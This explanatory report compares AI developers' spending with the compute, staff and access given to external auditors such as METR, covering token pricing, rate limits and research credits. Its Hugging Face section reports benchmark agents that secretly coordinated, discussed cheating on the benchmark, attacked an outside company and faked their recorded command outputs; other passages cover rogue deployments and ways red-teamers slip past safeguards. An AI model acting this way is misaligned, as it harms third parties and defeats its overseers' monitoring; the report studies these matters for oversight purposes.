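# The compute gap between AI developers and external auditors

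## What external auditors do and what they need to do it

In an external audit of a frontier AI model, people who do not work for the developer examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's safety claims. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build them. These companies test their own models before release. External auditors repeat some of those tests, add their own, and sometimes read internal documents and interview staff, so that governments, customers and the public do not have to rely on the developer's word alone.

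External auditing of AI developers is new. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

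*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose many authors include staff of existing audit organisations, defines auditing strictly. Under its definition, outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper says that frontier AI auditing in this sense does not yet exist, though it counts one or two recent reviews as early examples of the lowest grade. In everyday use, "auditing" also covers lighter work, down to a two-week test through a public programming interface.

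### How an audit differs from internal testing and from a benchmark

Developers usually test in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. Internal teams first assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they apply safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These teams know the system better than outsiders could, but they work for a company that wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The Forum is more reserved about outsiders, saying that they complement internal processes but cannot replace them. Both groups agree that outsiders bring methods and suspicions that insiders may lack.

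A benchmark score is much narrower than an audit. It is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, under a fixed marking scheme and one particular set-up. The score doesn't show whether the tasks had leaked into the training data, whether better prompting would have raised it, or whether the tasks measure what people are worried about. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples of this last problem. A test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology and be weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon, and a "capture the flag" hacking exercise may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks. Auditors run benchmarks too, but they also have to judge what conclusions the scores support.

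### Who the auditors are

The field is small, and most of its members specialise:

- METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners.
- Apollo Research, also a nonprofit, looks for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend.
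- SecureBio, another nonprofit, works on biological risks.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release.
- Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs are commercial firms that work on cyber-security and on attacks against safeguards.
- Academic researchers mostly test models through the same public access as any customer.

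### Three jobs

An auditor measuring dangerous capabilities tries to find the most a model can do in a field where skill could cause great harm, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks. A model's first answer is seldom its best, so the auditor varies the prompts, gives the model tools, lets it run for longer and repeats the attempt. This work is called elicitation. Where the developer allows it, the auditor uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, because a refusal can look like an inability. Even after thorough elicitation, the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Nearly every step of elicitation uses tokens, so a shortage of compute limits how far an auditor can raise that lower bound.

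An auditor testing safeguards assumes that the model could do harm and checks whether its protections prevent it. These include the model's trained refusals, classifiers (smaller models that screen what goes in and comes out) and the monitoring of accounts. Red-teamers reword forbidden requests, keep pressing over many turns of conversation after a refusal, or write a chemical compound in an unusual notation that a filter may miss. They need the version that customers will get, with every safeguard switched on, so an auditor who does both jobs needs at least two versions of the same model. The results depend heavily on the tester's skill. Brundage and colleagues write that this testing tends to cover one system at a time and often leaves out platform-wide defences, such as those against an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

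The remaining job is to check a company's claims and practices, largely using documents, records and conversations. An auditor may rerun some of the company's tests, judge whether those tests measure what the company thinks they measure, or examine the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the organisation's first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

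That exercise also involved compromises. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators write that they sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that they tried not to invite comparisons between companies. They stand by their conclusions but want clearer rules next time on what companies must disclose. METR's later guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers how to analyze a developer's internal incidents, and how to assess whether its agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up its research.

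Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Auditors generate facts when they run capability evaluations or attack safeguards, and analyse evidence when they review a company's own risk report. Buck finds it odd that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two as one activity, since they seem to require such different skills. Buck also suspects that outsiders will need to produce only a small part of the facts that matter.

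This distinction is useful for estimating how much compute auditors need. An auditor who generates facts needs many tokens, while one who weighs evidence mostly needs documents, time and people willing to answer questions. The distinction is imperfect because checking a claim can mean rerunning the company's test, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that full replication takes substantial time and computing resources.

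### The parts of an audit budget

An audit budget is everything an audit can draw on, and money measures it only roughly. The most visible part is model usage, which auditors count in queries (one input to a model and the resulting output) or in tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, by which developers charge). Auditors commonly receive it as API credits, which are prepaid or donated use of the model through its programming interface. METR acknowledges that companies have given it both access and tokens.

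Auditors also need their own computing power, which credits for the developer's model do not cover. They use it to host the simulated networks and code repositories that an agent works in, to run other models that grade the outputs, and to analyse a model's internal values when they have access to them.

Staff may be the scarcest item. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, calls staff growth the central constraint on its work, because METR has to compete for the same people as the developers. It has done so without accepting payment from them for running evaluations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. In Chiodo's view a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and what auditors need above all is access to people. (He was responding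 to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to embed outside evaluators inside AI companies.)

Auditors also have a limited number of days, which extra credits do not increase. Brundage and colleagues list, among the ways an audit loses time, interface faults that appear only after hours of running and model updates during testing that invalidate earlier results.

What an auditor can learn from each query depends on the depth of access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the model computes as it works). Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for everything else a developer might share, including training data, source code, logs, helpful-only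 versions and the ability to train the model further. The categories are not strict in practice. For example, they class a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as grey-box, but include it at their lowest level of assurance, where access is otherwise black-box.

Those levels show how they expect time and access to rise with the confidence an audit should provide:

| Level of assurance | Typical duration | Access to models | Other material |
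|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus chain of thought and word probabilities | A limited amount of non-public information |
| Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, with the ability to remove safeguards | Safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews |
| High | Several years | White-box access to all models | Authority to examine any area of concern |
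| Very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems | Full understanding of its hardware and governance |

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet achievable. They define the levels by duration, kinds of information and methods, but not by number of queries or tokens.

### What tokens cost, and why agents use so many

Developers charge the most for output tokens, because the model has to generate them one at a time. They charge less for input tokens, the text that the model reads, and the least for cached input, because they can reuse the work the model did when it first processed that text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $40 per million output tokens, $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

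Suppose an auditor asks that model a 200-token question and gets a 500-token answer. The input costs $0.0016 and the output $0.02, about two cents in total.

An agent works differently. It runs in a loop, in which the model reads a file or executes a command, sees the result and chooses its next step. Each call to the model contains the whole conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, so the model processes the early material again at every step. Suppose a task takes 50 calls, that the first call contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and that each step adds 2,000 more, of which the model wrote 500. The input then adds up as follows:

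50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,950,000 tokens

With 25,000 tokens of output, the total is more than 4,000 times that of the short question. Doubling the number of calls would nearly quadruple the total.

At full input prices this run costs $24.60, but caching reduces that to $2.65. Only 108,000 of the input tokens are new text, and Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text in the cache for five minutes, which comes to $1.08. The repeated reading adds $0.57 and the output $1.00. The run still costs more than a hundred times as much as the short question, and an auditor who wants ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would pay $2,650. The total also depends on the size of the caching discount. OpenAI lists its GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output, and at those rates the same run costs about $5.

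Measured figures are of the same order. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The agents used on average about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question and 1,200 times as many as a conversation of several rounds. On a given problem, a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times the tokens of another. The models' advance estimates of their own token use were too low and only weakly correlated with the real figures. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may use fewer tokens, but an auditor who has to request a fixed sum of credits before starting would be wise to ask for a wide margin.

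### Three separate questions

Complaints about underfunded audits often conflate how large the compute gap is, how it affects what auditors find, and what it means when an audit finds no problems.

The size of the gap depends on what auditors' compute is compared with. Developers need enormous amounts of compute to train models and serve customers, and auditors don't have to match that. The compute a developer uses for its own safety tests is a fairer comparison, though those figures are probably harder to find.

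How much the gap matters depends on the flaw. If a failure shows up in one query out of ten, fifty queries will almost certainly expose it, however much compute the developer has. If it shows up in one out of a million, fifty thousand queries will most likely miss it. Some failures may escape an auditor for reasons that have little to do with the number of queries. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. Sending more queries would not correct for this if the model could still identify the sender as an auditor.

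A clean audit result is evidence only about the problems the audit could have found, so readers need the auditor to state plainly what those were. The public has long taken financial audits as a guarantee that there is no fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues call this an "expectations gap." The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in developers' own safety arguments, and readers of an outside audit can make the same mistake. Even an audit with a generous budget can mislead readers if they assume that the result covers versions of the model the auditor never saw. A small audit can be honest if the auditor states which failures it was too small to catch.

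## What developers spend and what outside evaluators have been given

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported that November in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, or $227 million a day. The full cost may be higher, because companies usually exclude some expenses, such as stock-based pay, from an adjusted loss.

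The total includes everything OpenAI pays for, from the computing power that serves its customers to research experiments, salaries and marketing. Outsiders cannot tell from revenue and loss alone how much OpenAI spends on research compute or on its own safety tests. Without a breakdown from the company, they can only calculate what those amounts would be if each were a given share of the total.

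### METR's money, staff and tokens

METR is very small by comparison. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of organisations that seek grants, lists METR's operating budget as $8.2 million and its revenue as $13.6 million in 2025. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the figures may contain errors, and METR has hired more people since. If the figures are roughly right, OpenAI spends METR's annual budget in less than an hour.

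Only part of that budget pays for audits. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three workstreams: capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment. Much of this work is research into how to audit. Capabilities researchers look for better ways to predict which abilities could lead to a loss of control over AI, and study how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in practice. Monitoring researchers develop methods for measuring how well automated systems catch bad behaviour by AI.

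According to METR's *Progress Report*, between March and June 2026 the organisation hired researchers, some from leading PhD programmes, and gave full-time jobs to several of its infrastructure contractors. It also hired operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer. These hires should ease the staff shortage that Barnes considers METR's central constraint, though presumably not immediately.

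METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. But METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, so its budget in dollars understates the resources it has. The companies it examines supply these tokens, which are essential to its work, and can decide how many to give.

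METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through its account. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, the thieves used $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free, and nobody noticed for weeks. An organisation that was rationing its tokens would probably have noticed sooner. One incident is thin evidence, but it suggests that METR's work that spring wasn't limited by a shortage of credits for released models. It is little guide to how much METR could use the unreleased models that matter most in many audits, because the key didn't cover them.

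Sums of this size are not unusual for independent organisations. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a $600,000 grant for a compute budget from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, not an auditor. Three months later, the same funder gave it $22.7 million in general support.

METR and other independent organisations nevertheless feel "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development", according to a statement from inside METR quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*. According to the statement, METR is struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, keep ahead of new capabilities, and read and answer developers' safety claims. It also has difficulty running all the evaluations that companies and governments request while developing the science behind them.

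Most of the tasks on that list need people more than tokens. Running evaluations uses a lot of compute, but reading a company's claims uses very little, and designing a benchmark takes skilled researchers months even when the model usage is free. According to the statement, safety and security teams inside the labs face the same shortage. If so, part of the problem is the speed of AI development, which would make checking harder both inside and outside the companies.

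METR turns down both developers' fees and their employees' donations, so free tokens probably matter more to it than to an auditor that bills its clients. Firms such as Irregular can charge for their work, and the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have public funding.

### What recent audits had to work with

METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes eight assessments published between March and early November 2026. Four are reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, two are tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and two are pre-deployment evaluations, which examine a model shortly before its release. METR also published its study of four companies and an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, for a total of ten assessments in about eight months.

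The resources behind them varied a good deal:

| Subject and date of publication | Auditors | Time | What the auditors worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | 1 from METR | 3 weeks | Anthropic's internal systems |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | 2 from METR, 1 from Redwood Research | 6 days on site | About 1,300 records of agents' work, a large archive of their messages, and interviews |
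| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | 3 from METR | A "relatively lightweight" review | The company's report alone |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, October 2026 | 1 from METR, 1 from Redwood Research | 3 weeks | OpenAI's internal monitoring system |

Assuming a five-day week, the two tests of monitoring took about fifteen and thirty working days of staff time. The Hugging Face investigation took eighteen working days on site, plus drafting elsewhere. This is little staff time for examining systems that large teams build and run.

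The review of Anthropic's risk report was the most limited of the four. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that they used only the report itself. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators, and did not have that access. Extra API credits would have helped little with such a review. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it presented, but had no independent way to find out what evidence was missing.

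METR's study of four companies, which covered February and March 2026 and produced its first Frontier Risk Report, was far more ambitious. Most earlier assessments had dealt with a single model, but METR organised this one by company and designed it so that auditors could repeat it at intervals without waiting for a new product. The evaluators used models and private information shared by the companies, as well as tests of public models and published documents.

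METR's *Progress Report* describes the testing in more detail. The evaluators used four of METR's own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and set eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to imitate sunlight. They collected reports of incidents, some of them private, and asked the companies how they monitored their agents. They also measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without writing out any reasoning, since a model that needs to reason in writing is easier to monitor. They drew further evidence from the three weeks a METR researcher spent inside Anthropic.

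Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the study as taking several months and involving many parties. METR published the results on 19 May, seven weeks after the end of the period they described. METR says the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. In the same document, it warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. The study was thorough by the standards of the field, but its conclusions were already becoming outdated when METR published them.

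Pre-deployment evaluations become useful sooner, because they concern a product that customers are about to receive. METR published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But these evaluations cover only models that a company intends to release. METR considers periodic assessment of whole companies much more promising for risks from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The events of July 2026 at OpenAI support that view, since OpenAI did not plan to sell the model most involved.

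### The Hugging Face investigation

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The benchmark's designers had meant every target to be exploitable, but an estimated 30–40% could not be exploited in the intended way.

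The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the benchmark. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely because they hoped to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

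Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
- What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
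- How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
- Did separate agents collaborate to a significant extent?
- Did the design of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before in a general plan for investigating such incidents. The agreement excluded several others from that plan: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another one.

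OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine what happened before or after those dates. Their task was narrow by design, so their results should be judged against those seven questions.

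#### Three visits

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each time gave them more data or a higher limit on tokens per minute.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Token limit per minute | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 40 million | At most about 30% |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | About 30% |
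| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | Just over 90% |

A transcript here is the record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the final day, the full archive of 1.2 million entries. Entries far outnumbered messages because agents had split large files into hundreds or thousands of entries each. In their first report, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete their data was.

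On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to proceed with what they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data, saying that a complete collection would take substantial extra time. So during the second visit the investigators checked for themselves how complete the data was, by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of fifteen messages about the Hugging Face attack to an agent in their transcripts.

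OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then gathered a much larger set and invited the investigators back. This time Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a particular agent.

The extra visits changed what the investigators found. They did not discover until the third visit that some agents had successfully faked the recorded output of their own commands, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. They eventually saw this in about 7% of transcripts. They also realised that a term they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was the name of the agent that had organised much of the work. A report based on the original two days would have contained less than a third of the relevant activity and nothing about the faked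 outputs.

I would not attribute the improvement to tokens alone.

The later visits also brought better data, two more days each, and further conversations with OpenAI's staff. By then, the three people had spent weeks learning how the agents wrote and worked.

#### How the investigators used the credits

Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens, or close to five billion words. One person reading at normal speed during working hours would need about 160 years to read them. The investigators therefore had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of credits over the six days.

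Much of the analysis consisted of sweeps, in which the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to alert them. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Because the audit was so short, the speed at which they could use tokens mattered as much as the total amount. With the same assumed average, a single sweep would take about two hours and forty minutes at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and about sixteen minutes at 400 million. Twelve would take more than thirty-two of the forty-eight hours in a two-day visit at the lower limit, and a little over three hours at the higher one.

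At first, filters designed to stop people using GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking interfered with the investigators' analysis, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI let the investigators use the model without those filters, and they describe this access as crucial. OpenAI also supplied a version with fewer restrictions for some of the work.

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could properly absorb. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the output from the sweeps on large joint projects and on team structures, and in the last visit they had the same problem with the sweep on evading security checks. By then, more credits would mainly have produced more analysis that they had no time to read.

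The analysis was also unreliable. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human could have covered the material in six days.

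Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol was also a problem because roughly 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. An auditor with enough compute to run another company's model, or an open one, could at least have compared the two models' answers, if OpenAI allowed the transcripts to be used that way.

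#### What the investigators could not do

The other 95% or so of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" and did not intend for production. The investigators could read what this model had written but could not query it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Without access to the model, the investigators could not run experiments that might have explained the behaviour. They could not give it possible tasks in place of impossible ones, or remove the message board, to see whether it still attacked outside systems. Nor could they repeat the original set-up to see how often the same thing happened. No amount of credit for GPT-5.6 Sol could make up for this lack of access. Transcripts show what the agents did on one occasion and what they wrote about their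 reasons, but they are much weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. OpenAI met several of these requests, and nine of its researchers spoke with the investigators in some depth during a busy period. The $400,000 covers neither this help nor the investigators' salaries, though both were probably essential. OpenAI's staff explained how the datasets had been put together, which the investigators could not have worked out from the transcripts alone.

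According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including a search for causes in a model's training, could take weeks or months. At the daily rate of the six days on site, two months would use about $4 million in credits. This estimate is rough because experiments on training use compute differently from reading transcripts.

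The $400,000 of credits equals about 5% of the 2025 budget that Impala reports for METR. On each day on site, the investigators used credits worth about three times METR's average total daily spending that year.

### How the ratio depends on the comparison

The investigation used about $67,000 of credits per day on site, while OpenAI's total costs that quarter were about $227 million a day:

$67,000 ÷ $227,000,000 ≈ 0.03%

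Put another way, OpenAI spends $400,000 roughly every two and a half minutes.

The share falls to about 0.006% if the credits are spread over all 28 days of the investigation, from the agreement to publication. It is also lower if, as is usual, the price of a token includes a margin over the cost of producing it, because the credits then cost OpenAI less than their face value. Adding salaries and the time of OpenAI's staff would raise the share. With any of these adjustments, the credits are still a tiny part of the company's spending.

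The choice of denominator matters much more. If a fraction *s* of OpenAI's spending goes on some activity, the credits amount to 0.03% divided by *s* of the spending on that activity. The shares in this table are assumptions for illustration, not estimates of what OpenAI does:

| Compared with | Assumed share of OpenAI's spending | Spending per day | Credits as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 100% | $227 million | 0.03% |
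| Research compute | 50% | $114 million | 0.06% |
| Research compute | 25% | $57 million | 0.12% |
| Internal safety testing | 1% | $2.3 million | 3% |
| Internal safety testing | 0.1% | $227,000 | 29% |

The share of research compute is well below 1% on any plausible figure for the total. The share of internal safety testing compute could be anywhere from a few per cent to a large fraction, because only the company knows how much compute it uses for that testing.

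The ExploitGym experiments give a rough sense of what one internal test can cost. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and each handled a million tokens of new text, which is less than many of the transcripts contained, the total would be $200,000 at $10 per million tokens, OpenAI's list price for input to GPT-6 Astra. The higher price of output and the repeated reading of earlier text would add to that, perhaps several times over. The research model had no public price, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But it suggests that one large internal benchmark exercise may cost about as much as the outside investigation of it, or somewhat more, which is a very different ratio from 0.03%.

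Total spending is the right comparison for judging whether developers can afford to supply auditors better, and they clearly can. OpenAI could provide the same credits every six days for a year for about $24 million, and ten times as many would still be only 0.3% of its spending. A developer that refuses needs a reason other than the price of tokens, and there may be good ones, such as the security of unreleased models or the demands on staff who are already dealing with an emergency.

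Research compute is more relevant to whether auditors can keep pace with developers, because developers use it to produce the new models, checkpoints and agent runs that might need to be examined. If it grows quickly and auditors' resources do not, outsiders will see a shrinking share of what developers produce. But auditors' resources don't need to grow at the same rate, because most experiments pose little danger and one good test can often cover several similar models.

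If an auditor wants to repeat a developer's safety tests, the fair comparison is between the auditor's resources and what the developer used for those tests. An auditor with a tenth of the tokens can rerun a sample of the tests, but will struggle to repeat the ones that use the most tokens or to try many alternative prompts. Developers could make this comparison possible by publishing the number of tokens, staff hours and days each major evaluation took, alongside its results.

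None of these ratios shows whether the Hugging Face investigation was large enough. Its budget was probably adequate for the seven agreed questions by the third visit, because the investigators had just over 90% of the relevant activity and more analysis than they could read. They would probably have learned more from another week on site than from another $400,000 in credits. To learn whether the research model would do the same thing again, they would have needed permission to run it.

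## Rate limits, research credits and bug bounties

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had an invitation from OpenAI, free credits and a token limit that rose tenfold between their first and last visits. Most people who test frontier models have none of these. Academics, journalists and small nonprofits open an ordinary account, pay the list price or apply for credits, and accept the same terms as any other customer. But they don't have to agree on their questions with the developer beforehand.

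### How rate limits work

A rate limit caps how many queries or tokens an account may use in a given time. OpenAI says its limits make abuse harder, stop one customer from slowing the service for others, and keep the total load on its servers manageable. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so an audit team can't raise them by giving each member a separate login. OpenAI limits requests per minute, tokens per minute and monthly spending at the same time, and an auditor's work stops when it reaches any one of these limits.

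Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an allowance that refills continuously instead of resetting every minute. A cap of 60 requests a minute may therefore work as one request a second, and a short burst can produce errors even when the total for the minute is low. Anthropic also limits how quickly usage can grow, letting an organisation exceed its recent peak by only a fixed step each minute. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their usage by no more than half every fifteen minutes. An auditor following this advice would need ten increases, or two and a half hours, to get from one million to 40 million.

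Customers move up through tiers with higher limits. OpenAI promotes an organisation automatically as its total credit purchases pass certain thresholds, a wording that may exclude donated credits. Anthropic considers usage history and account standing, and may place newcomers in an "Evaluation" tier below its standard limits. These rules suit a business whose traffic grows steadily, but an auditor may send almost nothing for months and then need a very large volume for a week. Both companies accept requests for higher limits, but approval is again at the developer's discretion.

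### The time and cost of 100,000 agent tasks

A large test of an agent might attempt each of 1,000 tasks 100 times. Suppose each attempt resembles the 50-call run described earlier, with 108,000 tokens of new input, 2.84 million tokens reread from the cache and 25,000 tokens of output. That run costs $2.65 on Claude Fable 5.2, so 100,000 attempts would cost about $265,000.

They also need five million requests, 10.8 billion tokens of new input and 2.5 billion tokens of output. Anthropic doesn't count cached text towards its limits for this model, so the cap on output is the tightest of the per-minute limits. Anthropic publishes three sets of limits, which presumably correspond in ascending order to its three standard tiers:

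| Tier | Output tokens per minute | Time at full speed | Monthly spending cap | Time under the spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 17 days | $500 | 44 years |
| Build | 300,000 | 6 days | $1,000 | 22 years |
| Scale | 800,000 | 52 hours | $200,000 | 2 calendar months |

The monthly spending cap restricts a small auditor far more than the rate limit does. An organisation in the Start tier running at full speed would reach its cap in about 47 minutes, after 188 runs. The test is feasible in the Scale tier. An auditor who began about 39 hours before the end of a month could even finish without a pause, because the cap resets on the first. Organisations with a custom agreement have no monthly cap.

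To finish in 52 hours, an auditor has to start 32 runs every minute. If each run lasts an hour, the auditor also has to pay to host about 1,900 simulated computers at once.

The same test costs about twice as much on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $12.50 per million tokens for storing text in the cache, on top of the prices given earlier, which brings one run to $5.44 and 100,000 runs to $544,000. The time needed depends on whether cached text counts toward the rate limit. OpenAI estimates the size of a request from its length in characters, and its guide to rate limits mentions no exemption for cached text. If cached text counts in full, the test comes to 295 billion tokens. That would take 205 days in the lowest paid tier, at a million tokens a minute, 51 days in the middle tier and five days in the highest, at 40 million. If cached text doesn't count, the highest tier would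 need less than six hours.

The Hugging Face investigators' final rate limit was ten times the limit of the highest tier OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra, though it applied to a different model.

These estimates depend heavily on the task. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session on an older model, Claude Opus 5, with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. With caching, the session costs about 53 cents, including hosting. A hundred thousand such sessions would cost $52,500, which is a fifth of the estimate for Fable 5.2 but would still take more than four years to spend at the Build tier's cap.

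The public route is good enough for auditors who need only single answers, even for a broad survey, but poor for studying what a model does over a long task. Both companies charge half price for batches of queries that can wait. On Fable 5.2, 100,000 questions of 200 tokens with answers of 500 tokens cost $2,160 at the list price and should cost $1,080 in a batch. Anthropic accepts 100,000 requests in one batch, even from customers on its lowest standard tier. An agent can't make much use of this discount, because each call depends on the result of the one before, and Anthropic offers no batch mode for the agents it hosts.

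### Research credits

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits for work on subjects such as alignment, misuse and robustness. The credits last for twelve months and work with any publicly available model, and OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support. The thieves who stole METR's key used 600 times the maximum grant. A thousand dollars buys about 184 of the agent runs above on GPT-6 Astra, too few to attempt each of the 1,000 tasks once, or roughly 74,000 short questions and answers at the batch price.

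Research credits can also be slow to arrive. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually receive their credits four to six weeks after a review ends, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Someone who just misses a review could wait four and a half months for credits, and by then the model they meant to test may have a successor. OpenAI doesn't top up grants, but researchers can apply for another. Researchers who hit rate limits have to request an increase separately.

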